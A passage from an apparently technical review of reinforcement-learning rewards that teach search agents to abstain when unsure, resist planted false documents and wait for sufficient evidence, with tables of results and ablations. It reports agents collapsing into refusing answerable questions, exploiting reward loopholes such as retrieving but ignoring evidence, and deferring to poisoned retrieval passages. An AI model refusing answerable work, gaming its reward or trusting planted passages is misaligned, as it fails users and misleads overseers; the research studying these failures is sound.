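The correction therefore works like a quota. If every question had p = 0.5, the uncorrected reward would favour answering all of them, but the correction would raise r whenever refusals fell below 13%. This guards against collapse as long as some groups still contain answers, but it also means the thresholds above describe only the starting point. Those thresholds also omit the credit the agent earns for citing the passages that establish the answer, which has a weight of 3 against 2 for the outcome. The agent loses that credit if it abstains without citing anything.

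The table gives average results after a cold start. The thresholds for AWA-RL are those before the correction.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 0.20 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 0.40 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 0.19 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 62.8 |
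| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 0.25 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 0.50 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 73.8 |

With γ = 0.2, the agent gave 23 fewer correct answers and 157 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions than the agent with no reward for abstaining. It gave 41 more correct answers and only 6 more wrong ones than the agent with a fixed reward of 0.2. Its RA-F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, was 0.585, against 0.561 for the best fixed reward. The advantage over a fixed reward is modest, and smaller at high refusal rates.

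Training from scratch with AWA-RL avoided the collapse. With γ = 0.2, the agent refused 24.6% of questions, and its precision rose from 50.0% to 59.1% while its accuracy fell from 49.3% to 45.9%. With γ = 1, accuracy fell to 32.2% and precision to 47.5%, both below those of an agent that earned nothing for abstaining.

Another approach is to leave the reward alone and add unanswerable questions, for which a refusal counts as the correct answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, this greatly increased refusals on maths problems. For the search agent, the effect depended on how training began. When the agent was trained from scratch, making 10% of the training questions unanswerable led it to refuse 6% of the test questions, while making 30% unanswerable led it to refuse 52% and cut accuracy from 47.2% to 30.5%. After a cold start, which taught the agent to imitate successful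 answers, even 30% raised refusals only to 1.8%. The agent almost never refused after the cold start, so there were probably too few refusals to reinforce.

### Paying only when every attempt fails

Liu and colleagues use the agent's eight attempts at a question to judge whether it is too hard. Their method, BAPO, gives "I don't know" a reward of 0.5 if none of the attempts is correct and 0 otherwise. Answers that partly match the reference earn partial credit, and one such answer is enough to reduce the reward for abstaining to 0. The method needs no earlier estimate of p, and the set of questions that count as too hard changes as the agent improves.

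The drawback is that the value of abstaining depends on what the other attempts do. Suppose each answer has chance p of being right. If the other seven attempts all answer, abstaining earns 0.5 × (1 − p)⁷ on average, so answering earns more when p is above about 0.15. If the other seven all abstain, abstaining earns the full 0.5, and answering earns more only when p is above 0.5. Abstaining therefore becomes more rewarding as the agent does it more often. When Liu and colleagues tried this reward with no safeguards, the agent learned to abstain on difficult questions, and its accuracy improved less than under the ordinary reward.

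BAPO therefore withholds the reward for abstaining in two situations. Early in training, it rewards abstentions only while they make up less than 5% of attempts. Once accuracy on a validation set has stopped improving for several steps, it rewards them on every qualifying question except those where the eight attempts gave at least four different answers. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, abstentions fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps, then rose to more than 25%.

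The rule about different answers is debatable. Liu and colleagues treat varied answers as a sign that the agent is still exploring, but an agent that is guessing also gives varied answers. The rule can therefore withhold the reward for saying "I don't know" when that response is most appropriate.

They tested BAPO on 725 multi-hop questions from four sets. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 51.7% after training on correctness alone, and precision was 57.8% instead of 51.7%. (The paper describes these changes as 2.2% and 11.8%, which are relative figures.) The 14-billion-parameter model gained more precision, rising from 56.6% to 65.7%, and lost 2.6 points of accuracy. Liu and colleagues examined the safeguards by removing them from a 3-billion-parameter version:

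| Version | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BAPO | 44.8 | 52.8 | 16.8 |
| Pays even when answers vary | 43.3 | 52.0 | 20.4 |
| Neither safeguard | 37.8 | 56.0 | 35.2 |
| Pays 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6 | 62.4 | 53.1 |
| Never pays early in training | 40.7 | 40.7 | 0.0 |

In the last row, the agent got no reward for abstaining early in training, so it stopped abstaining and the later rewards had nothing to reinforce. Gao and colleagues found the same thing with KARL, which, like BAPO, rewards abstentions only in groups without a correct answer. KARL starts by using a correctness-only reward for half the questions. When they started with that reward for all the questions, the abstention rate was still zero at the end of training. Designers therefore need to make sure the agent still abstains sometimes while it learns to answer.

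Whether KARL beats the fixed three-level reward depends on how heavily errors are penalised. On Natural Questions, the Llama model trained with KARL got 42.7% of questions right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed reward. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, KARL scores 26.0 points per 100 questions and the fixed reward scores 23.4. With Qwen, KARL got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, so it scores only 2.1 points, against 6.8 for the fixed reward. KARL scores higher with both models on Gao and colleagues' own reliability score, which gives more weight to answering.

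### Do agents abstain on the right questions?

Liu and colleagues compared BAPO's refusals with the results of the agent trained only on correctness. That agent failed 76.7% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent refused, even with five tries at each. It failed about 48% of all the test questions on a single try, so BAPO's refusals were concentrated on the harder ones. Still, the correctness-only agent, which was trained on the same data, answered nearly a quarter of the refused questions correctly at least once.

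The 14-billion-parameter BAPO agent also declined to say where the director of *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The agent of the same size trained on correctness had answered "Shanghai, China". The BAPO agent ran one search, found only other films set in the Pampas, wrote that there was no information about this one and gave up. Its answer was honest, but it had two more searches available, and the reward for abstaining does not depend on how hard the agent has looked.

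BAPO and AWA-RL both base the reward for abstaining on how often the agent gets the question right, which can include lucky guesses, rather than on what a particular attempt has found. Suppose seven attempts each guess with a 10% chance of being right, and the eighth abstains. There is a 52% chance that at least one guess is right, in which case BAPO gives the lucky guess full reward and the abstention none.

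Learning to abstain also affects how the models handle other kinds of question, though not always helpfully. Wei and colleagues' Llama model, trained on CRAG, abstained on only 2.7% of grade-school maths problems and was slightly more accurate on them than before. But Gao and colleagues' three-level Llama model did worse after training on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Its abstention rate rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

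### The retest of AWA-RL

In the most worrying result for these methods, Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent on questions whose evidence they had deleted from the corpus, and it abstained on 0.0% of them. They used the agent's native prompt, which allows refusals, so a missing instruction can't be the reason.

The search limit is a better candidate. The agent was trained with up to 20 turns and five passages per search, but in the retest it had only four searches and three passages per search. Yang and colleagues found that, in one of their two test sets, 59.6% of the deleted-evidence episodes ended when the agent asked for a fifth search and 13.6% ended because its output was too long. In both cases, the agent was cut off before it had answered or abstained. The remaining 26.8% were wrong guesses.

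They may also have undercounted refusals. Their detector looked for "ABSTAIN" and for phrases such as "insufficient information" and "unable to answer", while AWA-RL's own phrase is "not enough information". If the detector missed that phrase, some refusals would have counted as wrong guesses. Even so, the true refusal rate in that test set was at most 26.8%.

It also matters which version of AWA-RL they tested. Agents trained with different values of γ refused from 1.2% to 38.3% of questions after a cold start, and one with γ near 0 would be expected to refuse almost none. In the retest the agent refused only 0.2–1.1% of ordinary questions, whereas the version with γ = 0.2 had refused 19.2% in the original tests, on three of the same question sets. So either the retest used a less cautious version, or the new conditions suppressed the agent's refusals whether or not the evidence was missing.

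The retest is therefore weak evidence that AWA-RL's agents make things up when the evidence is gone. It counts against the agent's usefulness under a tight search budget, though, because an agent that keeps asking for more searches never tells its user that it failed to find the answer. Allowing more searches may not be enough to make it cautious either. With a limit of eight searches and eight copies of a false answer in the corpus, it averaged 3.65 searches and switched to the false answer on 61.8% of the questions it had previously got right. A fairer test of whether it abstains would delete the evidence, restore the original limits and count "not enough information" as a refusal.

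## Fining wrong answers and discounting correct ones without evidence

Yang and colleagues' training method, EchoSpec, takes into account what the agent found in a particular attempt, unlike the rewards for abstaining in BAPO and AWA-RL. A wrong answer loses a tenth of a point, and a correct answer earns only a quarter of a point if the agent never retrieved the passage that establishes it.

### Altering the collection

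A program can apply this rule only if each question is labelled with the passage that answers it. Yang and colleagues therefore train on 3,968 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each comes with a primary passage, which states the answer, and one or more bridge articles that lead to it. For the question about when William Flannery's client entered publishing, the bridge article is about Flannery and names the client, William Randolph Hearst. The primary passage, from the article on Hearst, gives the year as 1887.

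At each training step the agent attempts a question six times with the original collection and six times with an altered one.

| Change to the collection | Response that counts as correct | Share of altered collections |
|---|---|---|
| Adds paraphrases of the primary passage | Original answer | 10% |
| Adds one to eight passages that assert a false answer | Original answer | 40% |
| Adds one to eight passages that assert the true answer | Original answer | 15% |
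| Edits the primary passage to state a different answer | New answer | 10% |
| Hides the primary passage and related passages that state the answer | Abstention | 25% |

The passages giving true and false answers are identical except for the answer, so their wording gives the agent almost no clue to which is true. The number of copies gives almost no clue either. Editing the primary passage penalises an agent that ignores the source and answers from memory.

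### What each outcome earns

The reward has four levels:

- +1 for a correct answer if the agent retrieved the primary passage, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
- α for a correct answer without the primary passage
- 0 for abstaining on an answerable question
- −λ for anything else.

Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and α to 0.25. Let p be the chance that the agent's best answer to an answerable question is right. With the primary passage, the reward is an ordinary fine of 0.1, and the answering threshold is the familiar 0.09. Without the passage, answering earns an average of

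0.25p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.35p − 0.1,

so the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29. The general formula is λ/(α + λ). An answer with a one-in-five chance of being right is worth +0.12 if the agent has the passage and −0.03 if it doesn't.

The discount also gives an agent a reason to look up things it already knows. If its memory is 95% reliable, its expected reward for answering is 0.23 without the passage and 0.945 with it. The discount is a blunt way to discourage guessing, because a correct answer without the passage earns 0.25 whether it came from reliable memory or a lucky guess. The program checks only whether the passage was among the search results, so an agent that retrieves it, ignores it and guesses correctly earns the full point.

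Both thresholds assume that the question is answerable. An agent that has found the primary passage can be sure that it is, but one that hasn't must consider that the evidence may be missing. The evidence is missing in a quarter of the altered collections, and so in an eighth of all attempts. In those attempts, abstaining earns a full point, while any answer loses 0.1, even a correct one recalled from memory.

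Suppose the agent has not found the passage and thinks there is a chance d that the evidence is missing. Abstaining earns d on average, and answering earns 0.35p(1 − d) − 0.1, where p is now the chance of being right if the evidence exists. Answering is better only when

p > (0.1 + d) / (0.35(1 − d)).

With d at one eighth, the threshold is 0.73. Once d exceeds about 0.19, abstaining is better even if p is 1. A fruitless search should also raise the agent's estimate of d. The reward therefore favours abstaining much more than you would expect from a fine of 0.1, mostly because abstaining correctly earns a full point.

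### A bonus that leaves the final choice alone

The agent also gets 0.3 points for retrieving the primary passage and up to 0.15 for the bridge articles, in proportion to how many it finds. It keeps this bonus whether it answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains.

Once the agent has stopped searching, the bonus is a fixed amount, b. The difference between the two choices is

(reward for answering + b) − (reward for abstaining + b),

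and b cancels. The thresholds stay where they were. A bonus paid only with a correct answer would not cancel, and would make guessing more attractive.

The bonus does affect how training ranks attempts that found different passages. On the Flannery question, an agent that retrieves both articles and then abstains earns 0.45. An agent that answers "1887" from memory earns 0.25, less than the 0.35 it would earn for finding both articles and getting the year wrong. Finding both articles and answering correctly earns the most, 1.45, so the intended policy is still the best one.

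### How normalisation cancels the fine

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the size of the fine. Suppose, ignoring the bonus, that k of the G attempts at an answerable question abstain and the rest are wrong. Abstentions earn 0 and errors earn −λ, so the mean reward is −λ(G − k)/G. Each abstention is therefore λ(G − k)/G above the mean, and each error is λk/G below it.

The variance is the average of the squared distances from the mean:

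[k × λ²(G − k)²/G² + (G − k) × λ²k²/G²] / G = λ²k(G − k)/G².

The standard deviation of the rewards is λ√(k(G − k))/G. Each reward's distance from the mean is also proportional to λ, so dividing that distance by the standard deviation cancels λ. Each abstention then has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each error has an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). In a group of six with two abstentions, these are +1.41 and −0.71, whether the penalty for an error is 0.01 points or 100.

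A correct answer in the group prevents the exact cancellation. The table compares the two kinds of group at λ = 0.1, assuming the correct answer is backed by the primary passage.

| Group of six | Attempt | Reward | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstentions, four errors | Abstention | 0 | +1.41 | +0.07 |
| | Error | −0.1 | −0.71 | −0.03 |
| One correct answer, two abstentions, three errors | Correct answer | 1 | +2.22 | +0.88 |
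| | Abstention | 0 | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| | Error | −0.1 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

With division, the group without a correct answer encourages each abstention almost five times as strongly as the group with one discourages it. This imbalance helps explain why Yang and colleagues' agents soon abstained on most answerable questions when the fine was only 0.1.

Their fix is to subtract the group's mean and skip the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already proposed this for mathematical reasoning, and also proposed dropping a correction for the length of each response. Both changes were meant to remove biases in GRPO. In the table's last column, the group with a correct answer has the larger effect on abstentions.

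The same distortion affects other combinations of rewards. *GDPO* (2026), which includes experiments on tool calling, points out that two attempts scoring 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two scoring 0 and 2. It standardises each reward separately before adding them up. But standardising a reward on its own always removes its size, so the designer would have to apply the weight of a separate fine for errors afterwards.

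*TIAR* addresses a related problem, which is that changing the reward for abstaining shifts the group's mean reward and so also changes the advantage of correct answers. Using its variable reward directly in the GRPO formula gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than using fixed rewards. TIAR therefore calculates all advantages from fixed rewards first, then adjusts only those of the abstentions.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) independently found that normalisation erases the fine when almost every attempt abstains. If only one attempt in a group of six answers, its advantage is +2.24 if it is right and −2.24 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the reward or fine. Normalisation erases EchoSpec's discount in the same way. Answering then breaks even when the agent has a 50% chance of being right (p = 0.5), as if the fine were one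 point. The agent therefore answers too often with a fine of 4.5, which should set the threshold at 0.82, and abstains too often with a fine of 0.1.

Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't rule out collapse, however. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on factual questions, without tools. They mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 on 500 held-out questions that the model could answer correctly. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so it was this signal that had taught the model to abstain on the easy ones too.

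Because EchoSpec's fine is small, answering every question on the original collection earns more than abstaining if accuracy is above 9% and the primary passage is always found. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B got 17–19% of the test questions right, which is above that threshold, but the discount and the altered collections reduce the margin.

Yang and colleagues also varied the fine in runs that used reinforcement learning alone. As λ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, abstention on questions with deleted evidence rose from 31.3% to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%, while accuracy on the original collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%. The fine therefore controls abstention, but not very precisely. In their main comparison, an agent from another run at λ = 0.1 without a cold start abstained only 32.5% of the time.

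### What the full method achieved

Untrained agents seldom search past the false copies, which leaves reinforcement learning little to reinforce. EchoSpec therefore begins with a cold start. A 32-billion-parameter model attempts the questions with a note in its prompt that lists the articles leading to the answer. Yang and colleagues keep an attempt only if it meets three conditions:

- It retrieves the primary passage and answers correctly, or abstains after at least three searches when the evidence is missing.
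- It searches for a listed article only if the question or an earlier passage has mentioned it.
- Its reasoning never refers to the note.

They then remove the note and train the smaller model to imitate the 3,582 attempts that pass, before 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark that plants one misleading document in a research task. Its main measure, conditional deference, is the share of tasks that an agent solves without the document but answers with the planted falsehood when the document is present. The table shows deference to eight false copies for versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Precision is the average over seven ordinary question sets.

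| Version | Deference (%) | Retrieved primary passage despite eight false copies (%) | Right despite eight false copies (%) | Abstained when evidence was deleted (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.2 | 41.1 |
| Correctness-only reward | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 37.2 |
| EchoSpec without cold start | 69.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| Cold start only | 47.2 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 33.1 | 47.0 |
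| Full EchoSpec | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 | 47.1 |

The full method halved deference compared with the untrained model. On the Flannery question, Search-R1 stopped after one search and answered 1890. The EchoSpec agent's first search returned the false copies and the article on Flannery. The agent then looked up Hearst's biography, searched for his entry into publishing, and answered 1887.

Deference also stayed low with two search engines the agent had not trained with, at 29.4% and 25.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's deference fell by a similar amount, from 70.0% to 30.6%. During these attempts, the search tool hid passages the agent had already seen, which makes it easier to find passages other than the copies. Seven released agents given the same tool still deferred in 60–75% of cases, so hiding passages doesn't explain the result.

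The absolute results are more modest. With eight false copies in the collection, the trained agent answered only one question in six correctly, compared with 27.3% on the original collection. A filter called TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and removes suspicious ones, reduced the untrained model's deference to 22.8%, but that model answered only 9.4% of questions correctly. Combining the filter with EchoSpec worked best, with 12.8% deference and 19.0% of questions answered correctly.

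Some of the resistance also seems to depend on familiar wording. A model called Qwen3-32B wrote the false claims used in training and in half of the evaluation. Deference was 19.0% on that half and 38.8% on the other half, where Phi-4, another model, wrote the claims. The gap came mostly from questions on which the agent missed the primary passage. It abstained on 30.6% of those when Qwen3 had written the claims and on 15.2% when Phi-4 had. The agent may recognise planted passages by their wording and distrust them, even though the wording doesn't show which claims are true.

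### Which parts did the work

The cold start was essential, because without it the reward and the altered collections left deference at 69.4%, higher than in the untrained model. The quality of the examples also mattered. When the 7-billion-parameter model produced its own examples with the help of the note, deference after the full training was 51.5%.

Reinforcement learning then reduced deference by a further 18 points but did not improve precision. To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time, in one run each. The first row below shows the full method with the same random seed as those runs. Across three seeds, the full method's results varied by about 4.5 points for deference, 3.3 for abstention and 1.2 for precision.

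| Version | Deference to eight false copies (%) | Abstained when evidence was deleted (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EchoSpec, same seed | 32.4 | 39.6 | 48.4 |
| No fine for errors (λ = 0) | 29.3 | 20.6 | 42.3 |
| No discount (α = 1) | 31.1 | 39.6 | 50.0 |
| No bonus for finding evidence | 29.1 | 40.7 | 49.7 |

When trained without the fine, the agent abstained about half as often when the evidence was missing, and its precision fell by six points. But the fine did not help the agent resist false copies. With eight false copies in the collection, the agent trained without the fine was right 19.5% of the time, compared with the full method's average of 16.7%.

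Removing the discount changed deference and abstention by no more than the variation between seeds, while precision rose by 1.6 points, slightly more than that variation. The discount seemed to help when the collection held eight copies of the true answer. Without it, the agent retrieved the primary passage in 26.3% of those attempts, compared with an average of 31.3% for the full method. The discount should matter most in this case, because an agent that believes the copies will be right without looking further. But a five-point difference in a single run is weak evidence for the feature that most distinguishes this reward from an ordinary fine.

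The discount and the bonus may also each compensate when the other is removed. The bonus alone still gives the agent 0.3 points for finding the primary passage, and the discount alone still makes finding it raise the value of a correct answer from 0.25 to 1. Yang and colleagues did not remove both in the same run, so their ablations don't show whether the agent needs at least one of them. They also did not combine the cold start and altered collections with a correctness-only reward, which would show how much of the fall in deference comes from the reward.

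### Milder and harsher discounts

Other designers have discounted unsupported answers by different amounts. *VideoGym* (Wang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to answer multiple-choice questions about long videos by searching transcripts, captions and frames. A correct answer earns 1 point, or 0.8 if the agent retrieved nothing. The reward then adds a bonus for relevant evidence and subtracts a penalty for effort. Any retrieval avoids the 0.2-point deduction, even one that returns nothing useful.

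The average accuracy of Wang and colleagues' agent rose from 60.4% to 64.8% when they adapted the choice of training questions to its weaknesses. Both versions used the same reward, so the gain doesn't show that the deduction helps. In a separate check on 160 questions, the adaptively trained agent answered 69.4% correctly, and annotators judged that it had both the right answer and sufficient evidence on 67.5%. Correct answers without sufficient evidence were therefore rare (1.9% of questions), but they were also rare (2.5%) for the comparison agent, which had trained on the same reward.

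In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), the agent copies facts from search results into a store, and an answer given while the store is empty gets a reward of 0 even if it is correct. This corresponds to α = 0. Combined with any penalty for wrong answers, it would put the answering threshold at 1, so the agent should never answer without evidence. But a single recorded fact satisfies the rule, whether or not it supports the answer. To encourage the agent to record useful facts, the method relies on a separate reward based on how often each fact appears in successful attempts.

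### Does the agent know when the evidence is missing?

In one test, Yang and colleagues hid the evidence and asked for Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname. Search-R1 repeated nearly the same query three times and gave a hedged reply that counted as wrong. The agent trained only for correctness made up a nickname. The EchoSpec agent ran three different searches, found no nickname in the biographical passages they returned, and abstained.

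On average, it was much less able to distinguish questions with evidence from those without. The Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of those with intact evidence, a gap of only about 10 points. The untrained model abstained on 49.2% of the questions with deleted evidence, so EchoSpec preserved much of an existing tendency to abstain that correctness-only training destroys, but did not strengthen it. The Llama agent did better, abstaining on 52.5% of questions with deleted evidence and 25.0% of those with intact evidence.

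Many abstentions on intact questions may have been reasonable, because the agent often failed to find evidence that was there. On the seven ordinary question sets, the Qwen agent declined about a quarter of the questions. These tended to be harder, since Search-R1 got 22% of them right but 44% of the questions that the EchoSpec agent answered.

Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Per 100 ordinary questions, the EchoSpec agent gave about 35 right answers and 39 wrong ones, an improvement on the untrained model's 29 and 41. Search-R1 gave 38 right answers and 62 wrong ones. With the 0.1-point fine used in training, Search-R1 scores slightly higher than EchoSpec, 32.2 points to 31.0, and EchoSpec overtakes it only when the fine exceeds about 0.16 points. AutoRefine, the most accurate released agent in the comparison, almost never abstains and gave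 about 45 right answers and 55 wrong ones. The EchoSpec agent would outscore AutoRefine only if the fine exceeded about 0.6 points.

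## Penalising answers given before the evidence settles them

EchoSpec's discount depends on whether the agent found one labelled passage, and applies only once the agent answers. In a game or simulation with known rules, a program can calculate how likely each possible answer is after every step, then score each decision to answer or keep looking. Sin, Feng and colleagues train agents this way in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), and call the method Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB).

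This penalty is meant to prevent premature commitment. According to *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), an early answer is premature only if the agent settles on it before gathering or using evidence that would change its path.

Even the strongest models act before they have the evidence they need. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had five of them control a robot in simulated kitchens, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23% of attempts. For the three most successful models, 43–46% of failures happened because the agent never looked for the evidence it needed. Typically, it had seen a drawer or cabinet several times but never opened it. In 9–11% of failures, the agent put an object somewhere before seeing what it needed to make that choice.

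### Scoring a guess without checking whether it is right

In one of Sin and colleagues' training tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cup 1 and finds a green cylinder, then lifts cup 3 and finds nothing. The red cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4, with equal probability. The agent can now lift another cup or answer.

Suppose two attempts reach this point and guess differently. An outcome reward, which scores only correctness, gives the correct attempt 1 and the wrong one 0. In a group of two, GRPO then gives every step of the correct attempt an advantage of +1 and every step of the wrong one −1, although both lifted the same cups and had the same evidence.

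RLVB scores the guess by the evidence instead. The simulator starts with every possible hiding place and its probability, removes the places that conflict with what the agent has seen, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In this example, the result, called the exact posterior, gives cups 2 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each.

A program called the teacher then compares answering with taking another step. For each possible step, it looks ahead to what the agent might see, how likely each observation is, and how good the agent's position would be afterwards. Lifting either remaining cup would reveal where the cylinder is, so the agent could answer correctly on the next turn. Each step in this task costs 2% of the final reward, which gives these values on a logarithmic scale:

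- answering now: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- lifting another cup: ln 0.98 = −0.02.

The gap is 0.67 in favour of lifting. The teacher divides it by 0.1, a setting that makes its choices sharper, and converts the result into a probability of answering:

1 / (1 + e^6.73) ≈ 0.0012.

It splits this evenly between the two cups, so it would name cup 4 about six times in 10,000. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same action.

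| Agent's action when cups 2 and 4 remain | Outcome reward | RLVB reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts cup 2 | Depends on its later answer | 0.00 |
| Answers cup 4, and is right | 1 | −7.42 |
| Answers cup 4, and is wrong | 0 | −7.42 |

Unlike a fixed penalty for errors, which sets the same answering threshold whatever else the agent could do, RLVB sets a threshold that depends on what another step might reveal. If one more lift would settle the question, answering now is better only when the agent is more than 98% likely to be right. If no step can help, the formula slightly favours giving the best guess at once.

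During training, the agent produces 32 next turns from the same point in an attempt, and the algorithm compares each turn's reward with the average of the others. With two lifts and two guesses, for example, each lift would get +4.95 and each guess −4.95. The algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty keeps its size, unlike those that GRPO cancels.

### What the simulator has to know

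To calculate the posterior, the simulator needs a list of everything that might be hidden, the initial probability of each possibility, and the chance of each observation if that possibility were true. These are easy to provide for four cups. A six-by-six MineSweeper board with six mines has 1,947,792 possible arrangements, though a program can still count them.

A web search has no such list. To score an agent looking for the birthplace of the director of *Winds of the Pampas*, a program would need every candidate answer and, for each one, the probability that each search would return each passage if that candidate were correct. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with unknown or open-ended rules would require estimating the posterior.

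Other rewards for gathering evidence have the same problem. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) trains an agent to identify a secret number from 1 to 100 by asking questions. Its main reward is the share of remaining candidates that a question eliminates, so cutting 100 candidates to 50 gives a reward of 0.5, as does cutting two to one. This reward also requires a list of candidates, and it doesn't directly compare asking another question with answering now.

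*CIGPO* (2026) avoids the list by measuring how much each new piece of evidence raises the probability that a frozen language model gives to the correct answer. Calculating this reward requires knowing the correct answer, so a passage that merely mentions the right name could score well without establishing that the name is right.

### Three models, three sets of tasks

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models: Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Qwen3.5-4B. They trained the models only on HiddenGames, a collection of seven tasks that includes the cups, MineSweeper and a search for a key in a set of rooms. They then tested the models on 756 new games from the collection and on two benchmarks not used in training.

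In one of these, Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small window, which it can move up to 35 times before choosing among eight or ten answers. The other is a text version of RoboQuest in which the agent chooses high-level actions and scripts carry them out, so its results aren't comparable with the 23% above. Because RoboQuest has no exact posterior, RLVB could not have trained the agent on it, and it tests whether the habit of waiting transfers to such tasks.

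The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models. The judged-belief method also rewards the agent at each turn for claims that a language model judges true. It resembles *Agent-BRACE* (2026), which trains agents to attach certainty words to claims about a text-based world. The judge has access to the hidden answer, so it can reward a lucky claim that only cup 4 is possible.

| Training | HiddenGames (%) | Pro-Worlds (%) | RoboQuest (%) |
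|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| None, but the model states its beliefs | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| Outcome reward with GRPO | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Outcome reward with PPO | 24.4 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| Outcome reward and judged beliefs with PPO | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

RLVB improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 17.1 points. Training on the outcome reward alone lowered scores by an average of 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 with PPO. One reason is that successful attempts were rare. After 50 updates, between 19% and 53% of GRPO's groups contained none, so the model could learn nothing from those groups.

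These methods differed in more than their rewards. RLVB's agents wrote down their beliefs before each action, while the agents trained only on outcomes did not. The teacher also played some of the moves in RLVB's training games, initially half, which took the agent to positions it might not have reached alone. Sin and colleagues did not train an agent on the outcome reward with both the belief format and the teacher's help. But stating beliefs added only 3.8 points to the untrained models' accuracy, so stating beliefs is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

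### The gain came from waiting

Sin and colleagues count the evidence as sufficient when the most likely answer has a probability of at least 95% or, in RoboQuest, when the agent has seen everything the task requires. Agents trained with RLVB answered with sufficient evidence in 51% of attempts on HiddenGames, 12% on Pro-Worlds and 74% on RoboQuest. The untrained models did so in 8%, 0.4% and 36% of attempts, respectively.

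The next table shows how attempts ended across all three benchmarks, again averaged over the models.

| How the attempt ended | Untrained (%) | GRPO, outcome reward (%) | RLVB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with sufficient evidence | 13.5 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| Right, but too early | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| Wrong, and too early | 68.9 | 70.8 | 32.4 |
| Wrong, despite sufficient evidence | 2.6 | 3.3 | 12.8 |
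| No answer | 3.9 | 0.9 | 9.7 |

Almost half of the untrained models' correct answers came before the evidence was sufficient, compared with less than a fifth of RLVB's. RLVB's agents also gave more wrong answers when they had enough evidence, partly because they had enough evidence much more often.

At the same level of evidence, the trained models were no more accurate than the untrained ones. On the HiddenGames tasks that end in an answer, accuracy rose by 18.1 points. Answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, while lower accuracy at the same level of evidence subtracted 8.5. On RoboQuest, answering with more evidence added 31.8 points, and higher accuracy at the same level of evidence added 0.3.

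The agents didn't learn to choose more informative steps either. They didn't need to in the cups task, where lifting any unopened cup is equally useful. Accuracy rose by 35 points in that task and by 51 in a similar one about matching buttons to lamps. In MineSweeper, where the choice of step matters a lot, accuracy fell from 1.3% to 0.2%.

Waiting for enough evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the agent can misread what it sees. In one cups game, it had to find an orange cylinder. It lifted four cups in turn and uncovered the cylinder under the fourth, so it had enough evidence to answer, but it took the cylinder for a yellow one. It concluded that the orange cylinder must be under cup 5 and gave that as its answer.

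Another way to make an agent wait, without training it, is to reject its first answer and ask it to check whether the evidence is enough. Sin and colleagues tried this on the untrained models. It raised accuracy on RoboQuest by 6 to 11 points but changed it by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks. In the cups, lamps and blocks tasks, the models usually repeated their answer. The prompts had already told them to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. Doubling the limit on their reasoning made no significant difference.

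### Answering against a stated belief

The untrained models often answered too early even when they had written that the question was still open. In one RoboQuest task, the agent had to put every cube marked with a triangle in a blue bin. After inspecting two of the six cubes, an untrained model recorded that cubes 3 to 6 were unknown. It then submitted cube 1 as the only one with a triangle, although cube 4 also had one.

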